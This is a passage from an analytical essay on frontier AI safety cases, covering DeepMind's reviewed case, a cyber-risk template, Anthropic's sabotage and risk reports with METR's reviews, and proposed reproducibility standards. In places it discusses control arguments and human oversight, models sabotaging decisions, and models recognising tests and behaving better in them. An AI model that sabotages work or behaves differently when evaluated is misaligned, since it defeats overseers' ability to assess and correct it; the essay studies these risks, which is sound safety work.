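This defence makes the case depend on oversight as well as on Gemini's lack of skill. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish an inability argument from a control argument, in which the model could do harm but something stops it. A control argument needs evidence about the controls, but DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. The reviewers also found no threat modelling or worked examples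 to support DeepMind's claim about human employees, although the diagram cites both as evidence.

DeepMind was more open about the weaknesses of its safety case than about the case's scope. It had already raised half of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' final list. It had pointed out that an AI may act too fast for human overseers, that developers have economic reasons to weaken oversight, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It still expected the conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining doubts as residual risks, but DeepMind did not say how large those risks were or give a reason for accepting them.

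The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for releasing its tests. They also said its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. Because DeepMind had written down each step, the reviewers could criticise the case in much more detail than a bare assurance would have allowed.

### The cyber misuse case

Barrett, the lead editor of the DeepMind review, had earlier applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about cybercrime. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute helped write the case, which is a template for developers to fill in. Its top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two subclaims support this, that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards" and that it "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

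The subclaims are much stronger than the claim they support, because they allow no risk at all and "unacceptable" leaves room for some. A developer who could establish them would never have to decide how much cyber risk is acceptable. But the first would be false if the system helped a single fraudster write convincing emails slightly faster. The developer would probably reply that such a small benefit doesn't count as help, and would then need a threshold for what does.

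The part of the template below the subclaims covers how an attack might happen, the tasks that stand in for it, the test conditions and the results. The lower rows of this table use invented details.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk |
| Subclaim | The system would not help attackers who use conventional methods |
| Risk model | A novice uses the system to break into a water company and demand a ransom |
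| Proxy task | The system has to find and exploit a known flaw in a test server |
| Test conditions | It gets standard hacking tools and no human help |
| Result | It fails in all 50 attempts |

If 50 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that the system succeeds less than about 6% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, which would still be possible, a criminal who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The result also covers only one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, so the developer needs a side-claim that the risk models include every attack that matters.

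"Unacceptable cyber risk" still needs a definition. A sum of money is an obvious choice because companies and insurers already estimate the cost of attacks, but the safety case would then count only monetary harm. Suppose the limit is $100 million and an attack shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. The hospital spends $5 million on repairs, and three patients die because doctors cannot see their records. The attack would be far below the limit. A stalker who used the system to find someone's hidden address might cause no financial loss at all. Barrett and colleagues suggest a form of claim in which the developer limits the probability of harm above a certain number of dollars or lives. This partly avoids the problem, but it would still not cover the stalking.

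They offer that wording as an example of a weaker claim that a developer might support with more confidence than "the system poses no cyber risk". The weaker claim can be more useful to the person deciding whether to approve the system. Suppose the developer is 60% confident that the risk is zero, and thinks the yearly chance of a major attack could be 10% if that is wrong. The decision-maker has to allow for a 4% yearly risk. If the developer is 95% confident that the yearly chance is at most 2%, and still thinks it could be 10% if that is wrong, the decision-maker has to allow for 2.4%.

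High confidence is difficult to reach in either case. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of the cyber case and calculated that 95% confidence in its top claim would require 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. With 90% confidence in each component, multiplication would give only 48%. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either method for every step of a large case, but the result is still a reason to be wary of claiming "no risk", because each component would have to support an absolute statement about what attackers will do in future.

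The subclaim about novel attacks has another weakness. Feakins and colleagues point out that the template attaches evidence to it directly, without explaining why the evidence supports it. That argument is especially necessary here because tests can't include attacks that nobody has thought of.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage described the risk of harm from its models' own misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the claim more fully, stating that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose no "significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was more specific about the system than DeepMind, because it named the models, covered both internal and external use, and extended the conclusion to future models within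 a stated scope. But readers could disagree about what counts as a "significant" risk or a "significant" contribution.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was particularly concerned that the model might have recognised some tests as tests and behaved better in them. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was not available when the release was decided, so METR's agreement in March is not an endorsement of the case as it stood on release day.

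Anthropic has also narrowed a claim after publishing it. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the company clarified that some of its statements about risk concerned only alignment failures similar to those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". Readers of the first version might have applied those statements to kinds of failure that nobody had yet seen. Anthropic recorded the change in a list at the front of the document.

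A claim can also become outdated while reviewers are still checking it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* included a section on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research and development (R&D). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) notes that the claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Mythos Preview. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. A claim that models cannot fully automate research can therefore be true even after most of the speed-up has happened.

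Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more elaborate. Its misalignment section makes eight main claims, with wording such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", works like a side-claim that the list of threats is complete. DeepMind's reviewers had complained that DeepMind's case lacked side-claims of this sort. "Sufficient" is vague too, but a critic can challenge the claim by naming a threat that Anthropic missed.

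Words like "unlikely" make it hard to check how the claims combine. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence. Two of them each make it "unlikely", and the other two each make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these words mean 20% and 35%, and an assessor who started at even odds would reach each figure from that line of evidence alone. Together, the four lines would bring the probability below 2% if they are independent, but would leave it near 20% if they largely repeat one another.

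METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) drew only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, November 2026), METR received a private version and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

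The second finding is more useful than the first because "low" covers such a wide range that METR and Anthropic could have different probabilities in mind and still agree. A threshold lets them disagree about something specific before the risk becomes high. The August report also lists an updated threshold for automated R&D among the changes since the previous report, so anyone comparing the two has to check which definition each conclusion uses.

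### Would stricter standards improve the claims?

Feakins and colleagues trace many of the problems to developers writing the case after the model is finished. In their view, frontier AI developers tend to test the model, find no serious problem and conclude that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers can call an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They would have developers start by identifying hazards and setting an acceptable level of risk, then keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service.

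Setting an acceptable level of risk at the start would help with DeepMind's wording, because the team would need to know what "severe" meant long before it tested Gemini. The reviewers similarly argued that tests of the product need support from evidence about how the company manages changes, protects its testing software and trains its staff. But the comparison with aerospace is limited because developers arrive at large models largely by experiment, so starting earlier would improve their claim without necessarily giving them much better evidence.

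*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set rules for papers that make safety claims about frontier AI. It distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a test, from normative ones, such as that the model is safe enough. A paper with normative claims would have to list each one with its scope and the materials needed to check it.

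The strength of a claim would depend on who could see the materials needed to rerun the test behind it. If authors publish all of these materials, they can draw ordinary empirical conclusions. If only a confidential panel can inspect them, the conclusions may still be strong but must carry qualifications. If no outsider can inspect them, the authors may report the work as background but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

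The rule would usefully make authors narrow their claims to what others can check, but it would not fix every vague claim. DeepMind has released its tests, so another laboratory could rerun them and get the same scores without learning what "severe harm" means or where "deployment Y" is. The list of claims and their scope would do more to clarify the top claim than the ability to rerun the tests. The rules would also cover only conference papers, so a company could still publish a risk report on its own website with whatever wording it liked.

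Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview to show how far current practice is from their standard, because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative at present. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

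### Can a general-purpose model have a defined environment?

The shuttle runs on one route, but people use a general-purpose model to write poems, repair databases and plan experiments. Developers may not be able to describe the environment of such a system at all.

DeepMind's reviewers think developers can describe their internal deployments precisely. The reviewers used public information to model an internal deployment as eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the person who reviews the work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the safety monitors. DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model itself. The reviewers do not claim to know what happens inside it. They want developers to state which teams may use the system, for what types of task, with how much autonomy, and with access to which tools and networks. A company controls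 all of these when it deploys a system internally, so it can describe them.

Someone who thinks the environment cannot be defined would reply that such a description omits the most important part. Each prompt changes the model's information and goal, and nobody can list the prompts in advance. "Coding" might mean fixing a typo on a web page or rewriting the software that monitors the model. Outside the company, customers connect the model to programs its developer has never seen. Feakins and colleagues describe frontier AI as safety-critical only in some settings, and a developer that sells access to millions of people may not know which of those settings its model is used in.

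A precise description may not make the evidence relevant either. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A developer could copy the deployment environment in every detail it had thought of, and the model might still notice a difference.

For internal use, the reviewers have the better argument, provided the developer defines the environment by what the model can access rather than by what people ask it to do. "The model helps with research" is too vague to check. The company can enforce a rule such as "The model cannot change production code without approval from two engineers", and an assessor can confirm it from the logs, whatever the prompt was. A model could still do harm through people. In DeepMind's test of decision sabotage, the model needed only to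 influence someone's choice, which no restriction on tools would have prevented.

A developer can define much less about external use than about internal use. It can specify which version customers receive, which requests it blocks and what it monitors, but usually not what a customer's software does with the answers. It can make separate claims for internal and external use, as Anthropic does in its August report. Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from external use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use, but describes it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".
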